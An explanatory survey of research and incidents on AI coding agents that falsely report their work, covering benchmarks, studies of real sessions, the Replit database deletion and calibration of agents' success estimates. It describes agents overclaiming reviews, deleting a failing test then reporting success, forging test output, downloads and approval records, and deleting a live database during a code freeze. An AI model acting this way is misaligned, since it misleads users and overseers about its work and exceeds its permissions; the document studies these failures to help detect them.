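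The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have differed from those that subagents helped to finish. For example, Claude Opus 5 left 6 of its 100 reviews incomplete when it had to use subagents and 28 when it could not. Its misleading share was higher with subagents (83.3%) than without them (75.0%), but the 83.3% represents five of six reviews, too few to show that delegating made its reports less honest.

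### What the agents missed

An overclaim does little harm if the unread files contain nothing important, so Smyth and colleagues checked whether each run reported each planted defect. Agents that overclaimed missed the defect in 58.2% of these checks (720 of 1,237), compared with 32.4% (342 of 1,055) for agents that touched every file. The rate for omissions was 42.0%.

Smyth and colleagues write in their plain-language summary, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), that skipping the files had "real consequences". Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

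Falsely claiming a complete review does not itself cause an agent to miss defects. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects, more than any other group, though many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. An admission changes the user's next step, because someone who knows that a third of the code is unread can hold the release or have another reviewer finish the job. If the agent overclaims, the same user may ship a payments service believing that all of it has been checked.

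An agent can also read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof containing an error, it sometimes approved the proof and described the faulty step in its corrected form. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of examining the version in front of it. If they are right, a transcript can show that the agent opened the file without revealing that its review was worthless.

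### How far the benchmark results apply

The 67.9% figure does not measure how often agents leave ordinary work unfinished. OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and repeating each one 20 times shows how much a model varies on that task but not how it would do on others. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding, with large collections of files, nested folders and defects whose evidence was spread over several places, partly because simpler collections "did not reliably elicit the behavior". The results therefore probably overstate the problem for small bug fixes.

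Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Even so, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers tried to prevent this with neutral instructions, and they point out that the real rates would be higher if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching.

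A reader could also object that a good reviewer doesn't need to open every file. An engineer deciding whether to ship a release might read the payment code closely and search the rest for known problems. OverclaimBench allows for this by labeling a report an admission when the agent discloses that it worked this way. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the remaining 120 or so for specific faults. The objection is stronger against the omission label, because a user who only wants a decision on the release may not expect a list of unread files. It does not excuse the 409 overclaims, in which agents claimed to have read files they never opened.

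### Complaints in 20,574 real sessions

Real coding sessions contain a wider range of work than benchmarks do, but they come without planted defects or a list of correct answers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore relied on developers' objections to identify failures. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used agents inside a code editor, and others used command-line agents such as Claude Code.

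Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. They had GPT-5.4 read each session and extract such episodes with supporting quotations. A second pass rejected episodes that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The category includes false claims of success, reports of actions that the agent did not take, and overstated coverage. It excludes predictions that turn out to be wrong.

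In one episode, a developer asked the agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

The 22.58% figure is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected to something, not the share of sessions with a false report. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes. If each came from a different session, 17.7% of the 20,574 sessions would have a recorded complaint about a false report. The true share is probably lower, because one session can contain several such episodes.

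From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns of all kinds became less frequent, falling by about 2.6 per 100 developer messages every 100 days, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of those that remained. A larger share does not necessarily mean that developers ran into more false reports. For example, if breakdowns per 100 messages fell from 20 to 10, and false reports among them fell from 4 to 3, the share of false reports would rise from 20% to 30% even though their number fell.

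A change in tools may also explain part of the rise. Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% with editor-based ones, and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The data are therefore only weak evidence that agents' remaining failures are shifting towards false reports.

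### The cost of the failures that developers caught

In 90.50% of all 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures cover every kind of breakdown, including ignored instructions and faulty code. They are less certain than the other results, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' judgment of severity in only 64% of a test sample.

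Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputed reports until the agent or developer had dealt with the problem. The median case took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time. The average was 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times don't include the time developers spent reading, testing or working out what had gone wrong.

The rate of damage may be low in large part because developers intervened. Tang and colleagues found that 91.49% of the visible fixes came after the developer pushed back, while agents corrected themselves in only 2.99%. A high figure was likely, because they counted an episode only if the developer objected. Still, most of these developers were watching the agent work and stopped it early. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as developers hand over longer jobs and check on them less often.

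### False reports that nobody challenged

A developer who believes a false report has no reason to object to it, so the most convincing false reports are missing from the 16,118 episodes. The episodes also exclude false reports that a developer noticed and fixed without comment. In the shop example, the engineer would have closed the ticket without objecting, and Tang and colleagues would not have counted it. The damage figures also miss faults discovered after a session ended, because these would not appear in its log.

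The second pass also removed some possible overclaims. Many chat logs do not show everything an agent did, so Tang and colleagues rejected episodes that depended on the agent not having carried out an action. This accounted for 35.68% of the rejections, or about 4,900 episodes. The rule was sensible, since the agent may have done the work outside the visible log, but it also discards any real overclaim that cannot be proved from an incomplete log.

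Yang and colleagues chose sessions from SWE-chat at random and took one report from each, so finding false reports did not depend on a complaint. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and commands, and another checked the results. They found that 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more.

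For this figure, Yang and colleagues counted claims of finished work along with wrong numbers, results credited to the wrong version of the code, and unproven explanations of why something broke. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. That proportion may not hold for claims that nobody challenged.

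In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organization, counted only severe cases and so reached a much lower figure. They studied 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, and about 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but then told the user "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

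*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tests whether someone reading only the agent's prose would get a false picture when the agent had the accurate one available. A report fails this test if it leaves out an error that appeared in a command's output or presents something as working when the agent could not check it.

Much of the gap between 2% and 37% comes from differences in how serious a problem had to be to count. One miscounted to-do file is enough to include a report in Yang and colleagues' 162, but would hardly count as severe. Anthropic also looked for clear problems, and its 1.8% for work wrongly reported as done or verified is close to Zhang's figure. Neither SWE-chat study provides much evidence about private company projects, because the sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs. Yang and colleagues add that sessions whose work the developer abandoned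 may have left no log, so even a random sample could miss some of the worst failures.

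## Invented evidence and invented explanations

An engineer who doubts a report can ask the agent for proof, but agents sometimes invent the proof as well. Developers have caught them making up test results, users and records of decisions nobody made. If the engineer then asks the agent why it did this, its explanation may be just as unreliable.

### The claim, the proof and the reason

Suppose an agent skips the tests for the shop's new checkout program and writes "All tests pass". This is an overclaim, supported only by the agent's word. If the agent adds a list of 48 test names with a tick beside each, formatted like the test program's results, it has fabricated evidence. The list can do more harm than the sentence because the reader takes it for the test program's own output. Readers ordinarily guard against overclaims by asking for proof, and the fabricated list appears to provide it.

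Suppose an engineer discovers that the tests never ran and asks the agent why, and it replies that it was worried about the release deadline. If the transcript mentions no deadline, the answer is probably a confabulation, a plausible account that fills a gap and has no reliable link to what happened. Neurologists use the word when patients with damaged memories describe events that never took place, usually believing what they say.

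The engineer can check the first two points by searching the transcript for the test command and running the tests again. The reason is harder to check because the transcript often doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

### Complaints about coding tools

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for failures of all kinds in 16,586 issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on the code-sharing site GitHub, about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, and three people then read the remaining 789 and confirmed 547 failures. Three of the labels for these failures concern misleading reports.

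| Label | Issues | Share of the 547 | What the label requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | An unsupported statement that the agent did or investigated something | Repeated claims to have undone a change that was still in place |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | Forged evidence, such as a fake log or data field | A false history of code changes that shifted the blame for a crash |
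| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | A flawed, unsafe or unchecked solution, presented with an authority that discourages checking | "Production-ready" code with 16 serious security holes |

"Deception" in this taxonomy is close to an overclaim. False assurance is a looser match, since an agent can confidently recommend bad code without misreporting its work. The taxonomy has no separate label for invented explanations. The nearest is "inconsistency" (34 issues), which covers explanations that do not match the code or the agent's behaviour. In one of these issues, an agent excused a skipped step by claiming to have relied on "visual scanning", an ability it does not have.

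The labels don't imply intent, but Al Hasan and Biswas sometimes attribute it to agents, writing that agents manipulate their surroundings "to feign task completion" and use their access to files to mask failures. A complaint on GitHub can show that a report was false, but showing that the agent was pretending requires other evidence.

The counts are also less certain than they look. One issue can carry several labels, so the three rows may cover from 86 to 189 distinct incidents. In a separate coding of what each agent did, Al Hasan and Biswas count 60 fabrications in bug-fixing tasks alone, more than the 53 in the whole taxonomy. The annotators agreed closely on two trial batches of 30 and 39 issues, but the total clearly depends on how a coding scheme defines its categories.

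A more basic limit, shared with Tang and colleagues' sessions, is that a forgery that convinced its reader produced no complaint, and developers who noticed one had to be willing to report it publicly. Claude Code accounts for many of the cases, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and busy issue tracker. The 9.7% is a share of confirmed failures. It can't be used to estimate how often agents forge evidence, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without a complaint. Still, developers caught forgeries dozens of times in ordinary work, so these were not isolated incidents.

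### The Cloudflare Workers complaint

The September 2025 complaint about a change the agent falsely said it had reverted is a good test of these labels. The developer's program ran on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's machines. The agent had also added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it would work on Workers. The live program crashed, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version.

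Al Hasan and Biswas label the case deception. But the agent also cited a clean `git diff`, which would have proved its claim, so the case is close to fabrication. The right label depends on what the agent did before it wrote that sentence, which the published quotations from the complaint do not show.

| What the transcript might show | What the statement would be |
|---|---|
| The agent never ran `git diff` | An overclaim |
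| The agent never ran it, but displayed invented output as proof | A fabrication |
| The agent ran it, and it printed nothing | A state error |
| The agent ran it, and it listed the changes | A misreading or a lie |

The third possibility is more likely than it sounds. Without arguments, `git diff` lists only changes that haven't been staged, or marked for inclusion in the next saved version of the project. Once someone stages or saves a change, the command prints nothing, even though the file still differs from the original. The developer also complained that the agent had pushed code, or uploaded it to a shared repository, and code must be saved in Git before anyone can push it. The agent may therefore have seen a real, empty result and drawn the wrong conclusion. In that case even "deception" would be the wrong label, because the agent would have had evidence for its claim.

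In another complaint in the collection, a developer told an agent to keep the existing design of a program's data-collection layer. The agent rewrote it, and the program crashed. The agent then described a history of Git changes that had never happened, which made it look as if someone else had caused the crash. This case leaves less doubt because Git records every saved version, so anyone could check the agent's account with one command.

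### Replit's deleted database

The company Replit makes an agent that builds programs from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than a week building an app with the agent and posted about the work daily. The Stack reported that the agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

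Before the database disappeared, Lemkin complained on July 17, his eighth day, that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports and had lied about a unit test (a test of one small part of a program), according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent invented 4,000 users, according to a Cybernews report reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database (2025).

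On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. He had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. When he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, it said yes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes its later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent had reportedly run the destructive commands after its queries returned no results.

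When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days. Lemkin's app had used one database for both development and live data, and SaaStr admits that the people building it had never thought about this. Replit began separating the two automatically. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation and started work on a mode that would let users plan without the agent changing anything. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of the incident, according to CPO Magazine. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses its production database while the editor keeps using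 the development one.

The fake data was probably not an attempt to hide the deletion, because Lemkin was already complaining about fake data the day before he reported the deletion. News coverage nonetheless tended to treat all of this as a single cover-up. Cybernews's headline lists the wiped database and the fictional users, and adds that the tool lied to cover its tracks. SaaStr also writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but the agent admitted it when Lemkin asked directly.

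Programmers often invent sample users to test software, which is harmless if everyone knows the users are fake. The agent's fake users would count as fabricated evidence if it presented them as real or used them to make a broken feature appear to work. Lemkin's posts support that interpretation, but The Stack pointed out that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

The false statement about rollback looks more like ignorance. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". It may have guessed, since deleted databases usually can't be recovered without backups. Lemkin told Fortune that "All AI's 'lie'", but he also acknowledged that the agent might not have known about the recovery options. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, because Replit's public quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.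 The same criticism applies to the agent if it could have looked up the guide, but nobody has published evidence on whether it could.

### A recovery that somebody else made

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673* (2026) describes a later case with much more elaborate false records. In May 2026, a developer reported that a coding agent running Gemini 3.5 had taken down a live web portal during work that began as a fix to the portal's login system. The account comes from a Reddit post, which Google had not independently verified.

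it-daily's *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident* gives the details. The agent proposed a change to 340 files that added about 400 lines and removed 28,745 lines of working code. In a second operation, it changed the portal's routing so that requests went to a service that did not exist. Visitors got "not found" errors for 33 minutes, until people restored an earlier version by hand.

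The agent then reported that it had restored production and rerouted traffic. Production was working again, so a user who checked only the portal would have found the report accurate. But the agent had not fixed it, and the recovery deployment it cited was one that the developer's side had already cancelled. A report can therefore describe a system's state correctly and still wrongly credit the agent with the fix, which matters if the user lets the agent handle the next outage because of it.

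The agent also wrote files into the project that purported to record consultations about the changes and a post-mortem (an engineer's written analysis of what went wrong and why). According to these files, an internal review had approved the changes, but no such review had taken place. When the developer asked about the files, the agent said it had invented them to satisfy automated rules that required such records before a deployment.

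This explanation is better than most because someone could check it. The developer had installed a third-party package of rules for agents, designed to look like part of Google's Antigravity coding product. it-daily reports that the rules told the agent to skip human approval, deploy successful builds automatically and retry failed deployments without asking. If the rules or the project's own checks also required a consultation record, the agent's stated reason would at least fit its circumstances. it-daily blames the package instead of the model, but that conclusion is too strong because the story has one unconfirmed source and instructions to deploy without approval do not require anyone to invent an approval.

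False records of this kind can outlast the session. The next agent that searches the project for context, or an engineer who reads the repository a year later, will find a document that looks like any other post-mortem.

### Experiments with broken tools and missing files

Incidents reach the public because something went badly wrong. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what agents do when a routine step fails, using 200 small tasks that the agents could not complete as requested. The title comes from research on organizations, where "upward deception" means hiding bad news from one's boss.

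They define it with a function Φ that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. *R* is the final report, *τ* is the full record of what the agent did, and *g* is the user's goal. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since both sides can only be 0 or 1, this means the report indicates success while the record shows failure. The formula identifies false successes but has no term for intent.

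The tasks covered fields such as medicine, finance and law, and used five obstacles. In some, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but the tool for opening it was broken. In others, the file opened but did not contain the answer, or the right file was unreadable and another with a similar name was beside it. In the remaining tasks, the agent had to download a document, and usually do something with it, but had no download tool. For some of these, the document did not exist. The instructions never encouraged the agent to lie. GPT-5 judged whether each answer disclosed the problem.

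| Obstacle | Average share of answers that hid it | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file reader | 62.5% | GPT-4.1, 27.5% | Kimi-k2, 97.5% |
| File lacks the answer | 76.4% | Llama-3.1-405B, 55.0% | Kimi-k2, 90.0% |
| Unreadable file with a similar one beside it | 53.6% | Llama-3.1-405B, 2.5% | GLM-4.5, 90.0% |
| No download tool | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.0% | Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 97.5% |
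| Document does not exist | 58.4% | GPT-5, 0% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 82.5% |

The third row counts an answer only if the agent also used the wrong file. The average in the last row is calculated from the eleven models' individual scores because the 60.7% that Guo and colleagues report does not match those scores.

Many agents then forged the document. They saved a file of invented contents under the requested name and let the user believe they had downloaded it. On average, this happened in 22.3% of the tasks with no download tool and about 45% of those with a nonexistent document. Some agents then read the forged file back and analysed it, so the final answer had a source that the user could open.

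GPT-5 often wrote such a file too, but included a note that the contents were synthetic. Guo and colleagues rightly counted this as honest. A labelled placeholder can give a programmer something to work with until the real document arrives.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often models hid failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent that may reply only "A", "B", "C" or "D" cannot report that a file would not open. Some of the behaviour that Guo and colleagues call deception is therefore partly due to the answer format the user set. Companies often set such formats so that another program can use the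 agent's answer.

An explicit instruction to avoid guessing and report problems also lowered the rates for the same three models, from 63.8% to 25.0%, 83.3% to 50.0% and 77.5% to 30.0%. Guo and colleagues call these reductions "limited" in their abstract, which understates them, since two of the three models hid fewer than half as many failures after a few extra sentences. All three models still hid at least a quarter of failures, which is alarming.

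With about 40 tasks for each obstacle, a score of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. GPT-5 helped write the tasks and judged the answers, including its own. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Every task included an obstacle, so the percentages measure what an agent does after a tool fails, not how often tools fail.

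### What o3 said about its laptop

Invented explanations drew attention before most of these cases. In April 2025, Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This version had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. It also claimed to have used a MacBook Pro.

In one conversation, a user asked a model for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and described the program it had supposedly used to generate and test it. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, the model maintained that it had used the program and said it had copied the number incorrectly. This explanation depended on a program and a correct output that nobody had seen.

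Transluce suggested one reason for these excuses, which applies to after-the-fact explanations in general. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how it had reached its previous answer, it had no record of the process and could either admit this or make something up. OpenAI has since trained newer models to admit more readily that a tool is missing, but the lack of a record remains a problem wherever a harness discards earlier reasoning.

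### Whether a false report is a lie

Lemkin said that Replit's agent lied to him. Many engineers reply that a language model cannot lie, because it only produces likely text. Both sides tend to argue about the word as a whole, when the accusation depends on several separate premises:

1. To lie is to say something one believes to be false, so that the listener will believe it.
2. The agent believed that its report was false when it wrote it.
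3. The agent wrote the report so that the user would believe it.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Some would drop the requirement that a liar aim to be believed, since a suspect can lie to a detective who already knows the truth. But nearly all keep the requirement that a liar believe the statement is false, which separates lying from being wrong. If the Replit agent believed its rollback claim, the claim was an error rather than a lie, however much it harmed Lemkin.

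The second premise doesn't require a theory of whether language models have beliefs if an observer infers the agent's beliefs from its actions, as with state errors. The agent then contradicts its own belief if it reports one thing while acting as though the opposite were true. A transcript can sometimes show whether this happened.

The forged downloads come close to showing that the agent believed its report was false. An agent that writes a patient's medical record itself and saves it under the name of the file it was supposed to download is acting as though the download had failed, since it would otherwise have no reason to write the record. In other runs, Guo and colleagues found log lines such as "Dose found: None", followed by an answer that gave a specific dose. By contrast, nothing in the Replit agent's known behaviour suggests that it believed a rollback was possible when it said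 otherwise, because it never used or prepared one.

Output that contradicts a model's report is weaker evidence that the model knew the report was false than behaviour that contradicts it. A model can receive "0 of 412 tables copied" and write its report as though the number were different, just as an engineer can overlook an error message on the screen. The output shows that the model could have known, which is enough to call the report careless.

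Written reasoning can narrow this gap. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' study that left a deleted test out of its report had already mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, so the omission is hard to explain as an oversight. Halstead and Westover make the general point that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done something it cannot do, an outsider may not be able to tell whether it hallucinated, tried to please the user or deceived on purpose. They gave o3-mini, another early OpenAI reasoning model, demanding requests, such as running code exactly as written, and report that its reasoning often revealed intentional deception.

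*When Agents Lie* applies the same idea to games. Each agent wrote down a private plan, announced a move to the other players and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the moves that broke an announcement were already in the agent's private plan. Mistakes or changes of mind would not produce that pattern. But a game can reward players for misleading each other, and a request to deploy a website does not, at least not openly. The result shows that models can plan to mislead, but not how often they do so in engineering work.

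Reasoning text is imperfect evidence because it is more output from the same model and may not include everything that shaped the answer. A plan to mislead that appears in the reasoning is strong evidence of deception, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence against it.

A researcher can also ask the model the same question under different conditions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first records a model's answer when it has no reason to mislead, then puts it under pressure to answer differently. A model that answers correctly at first and falsely under pressure is dishonest, while one that gives the same wrong answer both times is honest but inaccurate. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but no more honest. To test an agent in a similar way, a researcher could stop a run just before the final report and ask neutrally whether the download had worked.

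### Why a confession proves little

Lemkin told viewers on LinkedIn that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". Crane also published the PocketOS agent's confession, and the agent that invented a Git history later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. These statements mix claims about actions with claims about causes. Database logs can confirm a statement like "I deleted the database", but there is usually no evidence outside the confession for or against a statement like "I panicked".

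The agent writes its confession from what is in its context, which includes the commands it ran, the damage and an angry message from the user, but no record of the computation that led to those commands. A reader called edzieba argued under the Tom's Hardware article that a model that has to give its reasons draws on the many excuses in its training text and produces one that is common enough to be plausible. This may be too dismissive of models whose earlier reasoning is still in context, but it fits "panicked" very well, since people often say they panicked after a disaster.

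An agent's account of its own behaviour also depends on how the user asks about it. Lemkin's question about the deletion already said that the agent had acted without permission and during a code freeze, and the agent agreed with all of it. He later had it rate its own behaviour, and it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. An agent that tends to agree with its user will accept an accusation of lying just as it accepts suggestions about code.

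A confession is evidence of a lie only to the extent that agents that lied confess more often than agents that made a mistake. Suppose that angry questioning draws a confession from 90% of agents that lied and 80% of those that did not. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for incidents like these. If a lie and a mistake seemed equally likely beforehand, a confession would raise the probability of a lie from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. A researcher could estimate the rate of false confessions by accusing agents of deletions that they had not intended, or had not even carried out, and counting how many admitted to a motive.

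It is also odd to disbelieve what an agent says about its tests but believe what it says about its motives. Its claims about the tests are easier to verify, because the tests leave a record in the transcript.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between receiving a text and producing an answer. This work offers a way to check a model's explanation of its own behavior without relying on further statements from the model.

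In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was false, though the model had nothing to hide. That makes it a clear example of confabulation and shows that a model's false account of its own reasoning is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

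However, some models seem to have the correct answer available when they give a false one. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that representation engineering, a method that directly alters a model's internal patterns, can make models more honest. This method adds no facts, so it would be surprising for it to help if every false statement came from a lack of knowledge.

Neither result shows what an agent believed during a particular deployment. The addition study concerned a short calculation in a small model. The honesty scores are averages over many questions, so a method that raises them does not identify which statements were lies. To apply these tools to the Replit case, someone would need the model's internal numbers from when it made the claim about rollback, and companies do not normally publish these after an incident.

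### What the agent was trying to achieve

The third premise, that the agent is trying to mislead someone, may be false even when the agent has the truth available. Guo and colleagues suggest that models learn to produce complete and helpful-looking answers, and that a message such as "file not found" is only a weak signal against that habit. On this view, the agent fills in a missing document as it would any other blank. The false approval records in Incident 1673 fit this explanation, since the agent produced text that looked like a consultation log when a rule required one.

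People who prefer the word "lie" can reply that a human clerk who did this would still be to blame, even if the form had a blank to fill. That is fair, and the user's loss is the same either way. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the agent fills blanks out of habit, then clearer error messages, a place to report failure and a direct instruction should remove most of the false reports. Guo and colleagues' results give this considerable support, since the instruction alone reduced false reports by 40% to 61%. The results also show that the agents could recognize many of these failures once they had a reason to mention them.

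If the agent aims to be believed, its false reports should depend on what it expects the user to find out. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent in half the runs that the user will compare the report with the full log, and in the other half that the user will see only the report. An agent that fills blanks out of habit should make about as many false reports in both halves. If the false reports nearly disappear only when the agent expects the user to check, there is a much stronger case for calling them lies.

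## Overconfidence about whether the work will succeed

The engineer in the shop example could have asked the agent how likely it was that all three servers would end up on version 4.2.0. If the agent had answered "95%", the failure on web-3 would not have proved it wrong, because a 95% chance allows for one failure in 20. To judge such estimates, an engineer has to compare them with the success rate over many releases, whereas a single transcript can be enough to reveal an overclaim.

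### Probability and tone

"Version 4.2.0 is live on all three servers" sounds certain but doesn't give a probability. It implies no exact success rate, so its confident tone is harder to score than a stated probability. Tone and probability can also conflict. "I'd put this at only about 85%" sounds modest, but it is badly overconfident if such releases work a third of the time. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the opposite mismatch, reporting "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

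*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in a company's business software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was the best available, a poor one or wrong. Its reports therefore gave readers little help in judging the work. The software returned errors for badly formed requests but accepted bad business decisions without warning, so the agent got feedback on its code and almost none on its judgement.

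### Calibration and discrimination

To be useful, an agent's stated probabilities of success should match how often its work succeeds (calibration) and be higher for jobs that succeed than for jobs that fail (discrimination). To measure both, suppose the agent does *N* jobs. For job *i*, *p*ᵢ is its stated probability of success, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The mean confidence gap is the average estimate minus the actual success rate:

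Gap = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an agent can have a gap of zero and still be wrong about every job. The Brier score avoids this by squaring each error:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the jobs into groups with similar estimates, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average estimate in each group with that group's success rate:

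ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |average estimate in group *k* − success rate in group *k*|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of jobs in group *k*. The result depends partly on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

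In this invented example, three agents each carry out ten releases, of which six succeed.

| Agent's estimates | Gap | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% every time | +0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the six good releases, 85% for the four bad ones | +0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1 |

The agent that always answers 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates cannot help an engineer decide which releases to hold back. The agent in the last row has the worst ECE but is by far the most useful, because an engineer who knows its record can ship every release it rates at 95% and hold back every release it rates at 85%.

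### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

The probabilities came from a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work. Before the work, this estimator read the task description and explored the code. During the work, it saw the other agent's progress at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the estimator to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The estimator could read files at every stage but could not run code.

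| Model and success rate | Estimate | Gap (percentage points) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | +35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | +39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, hunting for bugs | +26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | +77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | +55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After, hunting for bugs | +40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | +37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
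| | After | +34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, hunting for bugs | +20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

After reviewing the patches, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, about twice the true rate. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting the work averaged 99%. Every Brier score in the table is worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering "50%".

The estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, even though the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to know an exact setting name in Chromium, the software on which several web browsers are built. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimator raised the chance to 82%, but the patch failed.

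This advantage may be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 overlap as much, and Gemini 3 Pro's two scores are almost equal. A safer conclusion, though still a surprising one, is that reading the finished patch did not noticeably improve the estimates.

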